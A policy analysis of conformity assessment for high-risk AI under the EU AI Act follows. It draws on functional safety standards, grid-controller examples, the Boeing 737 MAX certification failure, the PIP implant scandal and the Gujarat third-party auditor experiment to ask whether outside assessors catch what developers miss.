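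Employers never see how rejected applicants would have performed, but they could learn more by having recruiters read some low-scoring applications. Suppose a recruiter reads a screening tool's top 200 of 3,000 applications plus 100 drawn at random from the other 2,800, without seeing the scores or names. If ten of those 100 applicants deserve an interview, the tool has missed roughly 280 suitable people, plausibly between about 150 and 490. The sample from a single vacancy is too small to compare men with women, but a vendor with hundreds of customers could pool the results, as long as it also reported each large employer's results separately.

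Auditors would need the scores, the cut-off, the later decisions and some measure of performance, linked to each applicant's sex, age and ethnicity. The vendor holds some of this data, the employer holds some, and nobody has recorded the rest. The AI Act allows providers to use sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect bias, under strict conditions, but applicants can still decline to give it. Gerchick and colleagues suggest that auditors also report how the applicants who decline fared, which would narrow the uncertainty without asking anyone to disclose more.

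Employers also need to keep records long enough to compare a system's scores with how people performed in the job. The AI Act requires them to keep a high-risk system's logs for a period suited to its purpose, and for at least six months. Many new employees won't have had their first annual appraisal by then, so an employer that deletes the logs after six months would lose the scores before anyone could make the comparison.

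## Can a component be assessed apart from its system? Critical infrastructure

The provider of the grid controller sells only software. Other companies own the lines, breakers and power stations, and that equipment largely determines whether a wrong decision by the controller causes a blackout. The provider could therefore test the software thoroughly before sale without knowing how dangerous the software's errors would be in a particular network.

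### What counts as a safety component

Point 2 of Annex III covers AI systems intended as safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The European Union amended the definition of a safety component in July 2026. A component now qualifies if it is meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them.

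Two months earlier, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) had proposed a narrower test. The system must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure. It can do this by detecting danger, detecting the need for essential maintenance, preventing harm, limiting it, reducing its consequences, or supervising another safety system. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives examples:

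| Sector | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Detecting anomalies to support decisions on grid stability or shutdown | Forecasting demand, if other systems handle safety |
| Water | Sensing pressure in a monitoring system | No example |
| Gas | No example | Predicting when pipelines need maintenance |
| Heating | No example | Patrol robots that only detect problems |
| Road traffic | Adjusting traffic lights to the traffic | Analysing traffic flow without changing the signals |
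| Digital infrastructure | Controlling fire alarms in a data centre | Predicting network load |

Some of the Commission's examples are hard to reconcile. One page lists anomaly detection that supports decisions about a grid as high-risk, but excludes anomaly detection whose results a human operator checks. Recital 55 of the Act, as quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes safety components as "not necessary in order for the system to function". The Commission gives not being necessary in this sense as a reason to include a detector of heavy vehicles on weak bridges, and also as a reason to exclude a traffic-flow tool.

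The draft also covers only operators that a member state has designated as critical. The same system falls outside the category if a company without that designation uses it (McCann FitzGerald, *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, 2026). Operators need not tell the provider whether they have been designated. Under the draft, assessors should also consider whether a backup could prevent the harm, so a controller might be high-risk in one network but not in another with better protection.

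Providers of AI components for critical infrastructure use internal control, even though a failure could affect a whole region. Under the Act, the procedure depends on the area of use, not the number of people at risk. The argument that certifiers lack the right experience is less convincing for infrastructure than for hiring, because independent firms have certified industrial safety equipment for decades. A better reason for internal control is that energy and water companies already have sector regulators, and designated operators must assess their own risks under EU law on critical entities. But that assessment covers the operator's whole service and may not examine how a provider trained or tested the AI component.

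### How engineers assure control equipment

Many makers of industrial control equipment follow IEC 61508, the general international standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems, though protection relays on power grids mostly have their own product standards. IEC 61508 applies to a safety function, such as opening a breaker when a transformer overheats. Engineers give each function a safety integrity level (SIL) according to how much it has to reduce the risk.

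| Level | Used at most once a year: chance of failing when needed | Used more often or continuously: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

As in aviation, engineers calculate these figures only for hardware, and a higher level means stricter development methods for software. The 2010 edition of the standard advises against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above.

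A SIL applies to the whole function. Suppose the temperature sensor has a 0.004 chance of failing when needed, the logic unit 0.0005 and the breaker 0.008. Each part is good enough for SIL 2 or better. But the transformer is protected only if all three work, and their chances of failure add up to about 0.0125, which meets only SIL 1. A "SIL 2" certificate for the sensor therefore means that engineers may use it in a SIL 2 function, under conditions the supplier lists in a safety manual, but somebody still has to calculate the chance of failure for the complete function.

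In several sectors, the operator also writes a safety case, an evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a specific use in a specific place. British gas network companies, for example, need a safety case accepted by the Health and Safety Executive. Under internal control, by contrast, the provider's file describes the product and its intended purpose but does not have to cover each customer's network.

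Engineers also separate control from protection. The control system keeps a process in its normal range, and a protection system shuts the process down if it leaves that range. The protection system ideally has its own sensors, logic and power supply, so that one fault can't disable both systems.

### Learned components in functional safety and nuclear power

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report known as TR 5469, covers three ways of using AI: inside a safety function, in equipment that a conventional safety function guards, and as a tool for designing safety functions. It also divides AI technology into three classes. Engineers can assure Class I with existing functional-safety standards, and Class II with additional methods that are already available. No known set of methods is enough for Class III. The report offers only guidance,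 so a provider can't certify a product against it.

ISO and IEC are developing a fuller series, TS 22440. *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1* is to contain the requirements. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes the second part as guidance on the same three uses of AI. *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains the examples, was still a committee draft when the comment period closed in April 2026.

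Nuclear regulators have been more explicit about when AI should not be used. The Canadian, British and American regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) set out their views in a joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), which they stress is not official guidance. They prefer the simplest suitable technology because engineers can analyse how it fails. In many cases, they would place a simple conventional system alongside the AI to stop unknown failures from causing harm. If the consequences of failure are high enough, they expect that an operator would find it very hard to justify using AI at all.

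The regulators judge an AI system by how serious its failure would be and how much autonomy it has. People can check a design tool's output before anyone acts on it, but they may not have time to check a control program's. The regulators would accept some risk for a clear safety benefit, such as the lower radiation dose workers receive when a robot handles radioactive material.

One of their examples concerns a system that looks harmless when assessed alone. An AI program analyses maintenance data for a plant's turbines and recommends less maintenance. The turbines then shut down unexpectedly more often, which in turn shuts down the reactor and puts more demands on its protection system. Suppose, with invented figures, that the protection fails once in 1,000 demands:

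10⁻³ × 0.1 demands a year = 10⁻⁴ failures a year

10⁻³ × 1 demand a year = 10⁻³ failures a year

The risk is now ten times as high, although the protection system is as reliable as before. An assessor who examined only the maintenance program could easily miss this.

Regulators are still learning from small cases. In May 2026, Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, published the results of a seven-month project on two applications trained to interpret images or video. The report, *Regulatory sandboxing* (ONR, 2026), states that the findings are not a formal regulatory position.

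### What a relay still guarantees

The grid controller's provider can simulate thousands of winters, disconnecting each line in turn to check that the batteries never overload the remaining lines. It can also feed the controller false readings, delay its commands and try combinations of faults that no operator would allow on a real network. These tests are cheap and can find many of the controller's own faults.

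The results depend on what the simulation assumes about the rest of the grid. Other companies' controllers react to the batteries, operators switch lines for maintenance, and new solar farms change where the power flows. Copies of the controller can also interact. If 400 sites are each discharging 10 megawatts and the same software error stops them all at once, the grid loses 4,000 megawatts. Continental Europe's fast reserves are sized to cover a sudden loss of 3,000 megawatts. A test of one site would show only a negligible loss of 10 megawatts.

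A conventional protection relay provides a more limited guarantee, but one that depends much less on the controller. It measures the current in a line and opens a breaker if the current stays too high for too long. If the relay and breaker work and their settings are right, they disconnect the line before it is damaged, whatever the controller has done.

The relay does not guarantee that customers keep their electricity. Suppose two parallel lines can each carry 100 megawatts, and each is carrying 70. If the controller pushes one line over its limit and the relay disconnects it, the other line must carry at least 140, and its relay disconnects it too. Both relays have worked correctly, but the town has no power. Something similar happened on a much larger scale in Spain and Portugal in April 2025, when rising voltage led generators to disconnect one after another and each disconnection made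 the problem worse.

A relay is therefore a good way to protect the batteries and lines when a learned controller's reliability is in doubt, but that reliability still matters for the hospital that the line supplies.

### Two detectors with the same blind spot

An operator that doesn't fully trust one learned detector of dangerous grid conditions might install two. If each misses one event in 1,000 and their misses are independent, both miss the same event with a probability of

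10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶

or one in a million. Now suppose that a tenth of each detector's misses have a shared cause, such as a kind of storm missing from the data used to train both. Engineers often call this share β. With p as the miss rate of each detector, the probability that both miss an event is roughly

βp + ((1 − β)p)² = 0.1 × 10⁻³ + (0.9 × 10⁻³)² ≈ 10⁻⁴

The pair misses about one event in 10,000, a hundred times the rate that simple multiplication gives. Nearly all of these misses come from the shared cause, so a third detector trained on the same data would hardly help.

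The operator can check for shared misses without testing millions of events. In 100,000 dangerous events, each detector should miss about 100. If the detectors are independent, they will probably have no misses in common, but if β is a tenth, they will share about ten. The test is less reliable if the training and test data come from the same simulator, because it can't include the events that the simulator leaves out, which the detectors are most likely to miss together.

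A conventional relay is a better backup for a learned detector than a second model trained on the same data, because it has no training data that could cause the same errors, although one faulty sensor could still affect both. Under the Commission's draft, the availability of a backup counts in a provider's favour, but a backup trained on the same data as the main system deserves much less credit than an independent relay.

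### A learned controller on a simulated grid

Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026), in *Learning to Run Power Networks*, trained controllers for a standard test grid with 14 substations, 20 lines and five generators. The controllers had no batteries to use, and relieved overloaded lines by switching lines on or off and rearranging connections at the substations. Each run lasted up to 8,064 steps, or four weeks at the benchmark's usual five minutes per step, and ended early if the grid collapsed.

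| Controller | Average steps survived |
|---|---|
| None | 847 (10.5%) |
| Learned, reacting to the present state | 7,403 (91.8%) |
| Learned, searching ahead | 7,486 (92.8%) |
| The same, rewarded only for keeping the grid running | 7,937 (98.4%) |

The best controller's 98.4% is a very good result on this benchmark but less reassuring for a safety function. If the collapses came halfway through a run on average, about one run in 32 ended in a blackout, or roughly one blackout every two and a half years. That is about 5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is too high even for SIL 1. The comparison is harsh, because the test grid is under so much strain that it collapses within about three days without intervention. But the figures may also overstate performance somewhat, because they are the best results reached during training, averaged over four runs.

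Small design choices had large effects. A controller trained with a reward that combined several goals, including low costs and spare line capacity, reached only 4,484 steps. Training was slower and less consistent when the controller received information about the grid beyond the load on each line. An assessor would struggle to predict either result from a description of the system.

Zetto and colleagues conclude that learning by trial and error is not enough alone. Their controller also relied on rules written by engineers, such as intervening only when a line came close to its limit. They note that programs using such rules and search, without this kind of learning, had repeatedly finished in the top three of earlier competitions. This supports the nuclear regulators' preference for simple technology, at least until learned controllers perform clearly better on larger networks. Real transmission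 networks have thousands of nodes, and the researchers chose a small grid partly for practicality.

### How aviation approves parts

Aviation authorities approve some components separately from the aircraft. Engines have their own type certificates, and the maker of a weather radar can obtain the FAA's authorisation to build it to a technical standard order. But installing the radar in an aeroplane requires a further approval, and the installer has to show that the radar works with that aircraft's power supply, displays and other equipment. The required development assurance level depends on the aircraft's hazard assessment, so a radar that is acceptable in one role may not be acceptable in another.

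A power grid is never a finished product that an authority could certify in this way, because its owners keep changing it. The network operator is the nearest equivalent to the installer. It knows the relay settings, the weak lines and the other controllers. Under the AI Act, it must follow the provider's instructions and monitor the AI system, but it doesn't have to show that the provider's tests apply to its own network.

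This gap seems fairly easy to fill. The provider could list the conditions its evidence depends on, as suppliers do in an IEC 61508 safety manual, and the operator could check them before switching on the controller. For example, the provider might state that it tested the controller only in networks with separate overload relays and no more than 20 copies on the same line. Grid operators already test new power stations before connecting them, and could extend those tests to learned controllers.

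### Measuring what a component certificate is worth

Suppose ten network operators install the same certified controller and run it for a year without acting on its proposals. Each could count how many proposals would have overloaded a line and compare that rate with the rate in the provider's tests. If all ten rates were close to the provider's, the certificate would be good evidence of how the controller would perform on an eleventh network. If the rates differed by a factor of ten, each operator would need its own assessment, and the certificate would mainly serve to exclude bad products.

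Operators can't learn how the rest of the grid would react to a controller until it acts, so they would also need a limited trial in which it runs a few batteries behind conventional relays. Blackouts are too rare to provide useful statistics, but relays operate much more often. Operators could count relay operations before and after the trial begins, and investigate whether each one came from a fault in the controller, a condition outside the provider's tests, or a reaction elsewhere in the network. If most came from faults in the controller, regulators should demand stronger evidence from providers before sale, but if most came from the network, the same effort would do more good in assessing each installation.

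## Do outside assessors catch what developers miss?

A network operator that buys a certified controller has to trust whoever checked the provider's tests. In aviation, a public authority makes the final decision, and manufacturers' own employees make many of the findings behind it. People who recommend aviation as a model often cite the authority's independence, but an independent authority can do little without the relevant facts, as the Boeing 737 MAX shows.

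### Manufacturers' employees who act for the FAA

US law lets the FAA delegate certification work to private individuals or organisations, known as designees. A company receives this power through an "organization designation authorization" (ODA), under which a unit of its employees reviews their colleagues' work and can find, on the FAA's behalf, that part of a design meets the rules. According to the FAA's proposed rule on disclosing safety information (Federal Register, 2024), a manufacturer may therefore submit a safety assessment to a designee instead of to the FAA. Nearly every American company with a type certificate for a large airliner also holds an ODA.

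The FAA leaves some certification work to manufacturers partly because of cost. In 2019 its acting head told the Senate that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. Another reason is expertise, since the engineers who best understand a new flight control system usually work for the company designing it.

Delegation can't be disastrous in itself, because flying became much safer over decades throughout which the FAA relied on designees. But it puts employees in an awkward position. In a 2016 Boeing survey, later published by a House committee, 39% of responding employees who acted for the FAA said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

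### What MCAS did

The 737 MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and sat in a different position, which changed how the aeroplane handled. To meet the FAA's handling standards, Boeing added a function called MCAS (maneuvering characteristics augmentation system) to the flight control software. MCAS moved the stabiliser to push the nose down if a sensor reading for the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was too high while the pilots were flying manually with the flaps retracted.

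Boeing originally designed MCAS for high altitudes, with a limit of 0.55 degrees of stabiliser movement. It later extended the function to low altitudes and speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The aeroplane had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor gave a false high reading, MCAS pushed the nose down. It could do so again five seconds after the pilots corrected it.

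Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds. The final version of MCAS moved the stabiliser by roughly 0.27 degrees a second, so a four-second response would limit the movement to about 1.1 degrees, while a ten-second response would allow the full 2.5. In a 2012 simulator test, before Boeing extended MCAS, one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond and described the result as catastrophic.

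Investigators found that Boeing's safety assessments considered a single activation of MCAS but not repeated ones. They concluded that Boeing should have classified an MCAS malfunction as catastrophic. MCAS could not then have relied on one sensor, because the rules don't allow a single failure to be catastrophic.

### The two crashes

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed after take-off in Indonesia, killing 189 people. One sensor was reading about 21 degrees too high, and the pilots countered MCAS more than 20 times before they lost control. A different crew had faced the same fault in the same aeroplane the day before. With help from a third pilot in the cockpit, they switched off the electric trim and landed safely. Pilots could therefore respond as Boeing had assumed, but airlines could not count on them to do so.

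The FAA reminded pilots of the procedure. It estimated that, without a fix, the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing revised the software. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing 157 people. The crew had switched off the electric trim, but the engines had stayed at take-off power, and the resulting speed made the aeroplane harder to control and the manual trim wheel very hard to turn. China grounded the type on 11 March, EASA on 12 March, and the FAA on 13 March.

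### What Boeing did not disclose

The investigations generally found that Boeing had not adequately told the FAA about the wider role of MCAS, according to the Federal Register. Boeing had also asked the FAA staff responsible for pilot training to leave MCAS out of the manuals. The training staff agreed without knowing that MCAS now worked at low speeds, although Boeing had told other FAA staff. In a 2021 settlement with US prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the training staff. Prosecutors charged one of the two, and a jury acquitted him.

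In 2015 a Boeing engineer asked colleagues whether the failure of a single sensor could cause trouble on the 737 MAX. An outside assessor with access to that exchange would have had good reason to investigate. EASA, which is independent of Boeing and the FAA, also approved the plane before the crashes, but it relied largely on the FAA's work. A second authority adds little protection if it depends on the same incomplete account.

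### Correct software, wrong requirements

When the sensor reported a high angle of attack, MCAS moved the stabiliser, as its requirements specified. The tests and reviews in DO-178C check whether software meets its requirements, and MCAS did. The error was in the requirements, which engineers are supposed to validate before anyone writes the code.

Boeing fixed MCAS by changing what the software is supposed to do. The revised version compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree. It activates only once for each high-angle event, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the control column.

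The two 737 MAX crashes therefore don't change the record Levy and Perl cite, in which no crash has been attributed to failed DO-178 software. That record is good evidence that the standard helps developers find coding errors, but not that the software's requirements were right.

A learned system can fail in the same way, except that the fault lies in its training labels instead of its requirements. Epic's first sepsis model is an example. Its labels depended on doctors' actions, and an assessor who only recalculated its accuracy from those labels would probably have confirmed Epic's figure. An assessor could find the fault only by asking whether the labels marked the true onset of sepsis, which requires clinical knowledge and permission to question the developer's definition of success.

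### The reforms since 2020

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which directs the FAA to require manufacturers to disclose any system that can affect an airliner's flight path without a pilot's command, any failure likely to be hazardous or catastrophic, and any handling problem that software compensates for. MCAS would have been hard to leave out of such a disclosure. Manufacturers must give the FAA this information even where it has delegated the findings, and must report later changes that would materially alter it.

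The Act also requires the FAA to approve individual members of ODA units and to check assumptions about pilots' behaviour before it delegates findings on critical design features. Companies can face penalties for pressuring unit members.

The FAA took more than three years to propose the disclosure rule. It expects compliance to cost little because manufacturers already submit much of the information. If so, the rule will be of benefit mainly by making it a clear violation to withhold the rest. In February 2024, a congressionally mandated expert panel reported that Boeing's restructured ODA still left opportunities for retaliation against unit members. The FAA renewed Boeing's authorization for three years in 2025, so delegation is still part of American certification in 2026, under closer supervision.

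### A notified body and a hidden gel

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) had European approval for breast implants filled with medical-grade silicone, but it filled many with a cheaper industrial gel. TÜV Rheinland, the notified body that PIP hired, assessed the company's quality system and design file. TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice, and never examined the business records or had the implants inspected. PIP's staff hid the industrial gel before the visits. French government inspectors found it in 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures. By then hundreds of thousands of women had received PIP implants.

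A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued TÜV Rheinland. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or check business records, but had to take all necessary steps once it had evidence that a device might not comply. The court left it to national law to decide whether a notified body is liable to patients. Germany's highest civil court rejected Schmitt's claim that year, but a Paris appeal court found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. TÜV Rheinland says that PIP deceived it too.

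Like the FAA with MCAS, TÜV Rheinland lacked a crucial fact, but it could have looked for it in PIP's purchase records, which would have shown that PIP was buying far too little approved gel for the number of implants it sold. European medical device law now requires unannounced audits at least once every five years. Annex VII of the AI Act requires periodic audits but doesn't say that any must be unannounced.

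Substituting a different product for the approved one is easier to detect when the product is software. An assessor can compute a digital fingerprint of the approved model's file, and anyone with access to the installed file can check that it matches. A match would not reveal that a provider had lied about where its training data came from or had quietly dropped difficult patient cases from the test set. To detect either, the assessor would need the original records.

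### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on assessors' incentives comes from pollution control. In Gujarat, India, factories with high pollution potential had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator on a two-year experiment, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to new auditing rules and left the other 240 under the old ones.

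The new rules had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees. Plants under the old rules reported paying about 24,000 on average, which was often too little to cover the measurements.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
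4. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the engineers' earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old rules, 29% of readings falsely showed that a plant met the pollution standard. Many of the reported values were just below the limit. The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some firms audited plants under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so incentives explain the result better than differences in honesty or skill between firms.

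The plants' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from a research network that includes the experimenters, puts the fall at 28%. But part of the difference came from a few very dirty plants under the old rules. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the effect shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

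Under the old rules, about 57% of readings truly met the standard. That share rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. Nearly all the improvement came from the worst polluters. This makes sense because the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where readings were more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where they were less than one and a half times the limit.

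Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015. 3ie, an organisation that funds impact evaluations, attributes the reform's success partly to local conditions, including broad agreement among industry and auditors that the old system wasn't working.

### How far the result transfers to AI

The conflict of interest is much the same, since a provider that needs a notified body chooses and pays it. The experiment shows that this arrangement can corrupt even simple measurements, and that a regulator can fix it at modest cost. The researchers tentatively estimated costs of $1,300 per plant and benefits of $7,300.

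Repeat checks should work even better for some AI tests. Pollution varies from day to day, but a second assessor with the same model, data and settings should get almost exactly the same accuracy figure. Such checks also deter cheating when they cover only a fifth of the work. An assessor that falsifies five reports has a

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

chance that a checker will examine at least one of them.

But the Gujarat auditors knew how to measure pollution, and many of them reported false results. An AI assessor may honestly fail to notice that the test patients are unrepresentative. Random assignment and better pay would not fix that, and a second assessor with the same training might miss it too. Truthful reporting also doesn't help much if nobody acts on it. The Gujarat plants cut their pollution because they feared the regulator, whereas the low impact ratios that New York's auditors published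 for hiring tools had no automatic consequence.

The experiment introduced the four parts of the reform together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Random assignment alone might achieve little, because an assigned auditor whose fee was too small to pay for real tests would still have a reason to skip them.

### Few assessors to choose from

In late 2026, probably very few notified bodies, and possibly none, had been designated under the AI Act. Team-NB, the association of medical device notified bodies, said in May that designation could begin only after the EU and member states had adopted implementing acts, perhaps in early 2027. On that timetable, no medical device body would have been designated yet. Until they are designated, existing bodies can work only under the Digital Omnibus's stopgap.

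Member states have also been late to appoint the authorities that designate these bodies. The deadline was August 2025. By 17 June 2026, only nine of the 27 had appointed both their notifying and market surveillance authorities, and six had appointed neither, according to a tally by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk.

DEKRA (2026), a German testing company, announced in March that it was the first body accredited to certify biometric AI systems under the Act. Accreditation shows that a body is competent, but before it can issue certificates, a national authority must also designate it and notify the Commission and the other member states, according to *Notification*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

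To qualify, a notified body needs permanent access to staff who understand the relevant kinds of AI, the data and the Act's requirements. It must not help design the systems it assesses or advise their providers. For Annex VII, Europe's accreditation bodies prefer a standard for certifying products over one for auditing management systems. Jacobs and colleagues agree, because a body accredited only for management systems lacks the competence to assess the technology. These requirements are sensible, but they reduce the number of eligible assessors, since many people with experience building medical AI work for the companies that sell it. The FAA delegates certification work partly for the same reason.

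Even a qualified assessor may have too little access. The access Annex VII gives, which includes the model's parameters only as a last resort, may be enough to recalculate an accuracy figure. But to find a question like the one raised about MCAS in 2015, the assessor would also need to see failed test runs and internal objections, and to interview engineers without their managers present.

### Three ways to appoint an assessor

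| | Developer chooses and pays | Regulator assigns from a pool | Public authority assesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Notified bodies under the AI Act | Gujarat's pollution auditors | FAA and EASA |
| Can a strict assessor lose the client? | Yes | Not directly | No |
| Knowledge of the product | Can build up over years | Lost if assignments change often | Depends on staff and on delegation |
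| Main risk | Lenient reports | Too few competent assessors | Delay, political pressure or reliance on the developer |

Assigning assessors from a pool looks like the best choice for medical AI once there are enough notified bodies. Assignments could last several years to give assessors time to learn a product. Duflo and colleagues suggest this for financial audits, where understanding a new client is expensive. For a small number of very dangerous systems, a public authority is more practical. Under the White House accord, companies hire their own auditors for frontier models.

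Regulators can start repeat checks before a pool exists. A market surveillance authority could rerun the tests for a random fifth of certified products and a random fifth of CV-screening tools whose providers used internal control. If the two groups had similar error rates, outside certification would be adding little to the accuracy of test reports.

A direct comparison would need systems with known faults. Researchers could plant realistic faults in working sepsis alerts and CV-screening tools, such as test patients who also appear in the training data, or a definition of sepsis that depends on treatment. They could then give the systems to the developers' own reviewers, assessors the developers chose, assessors assigned at random, and a public team. To reliably tell a group that finds 40% of the faults from one that finds 60%, they would need about 95 planted faults per group, or more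 if faults in the same system tend to be found together.

Half of each group should get only the technical documentation, and the other half should get the model, the data and the developers' internal records. Each assessor should give the researchers a confidential list of faults before writing the official report. If chosen assessors found as many faults as assigned ones but reported fewer, regulators should change who appoints and pays them. If assessors in all the groups missed the same faults unless they had the internal records, stronger rights of access would help more than greater independence.
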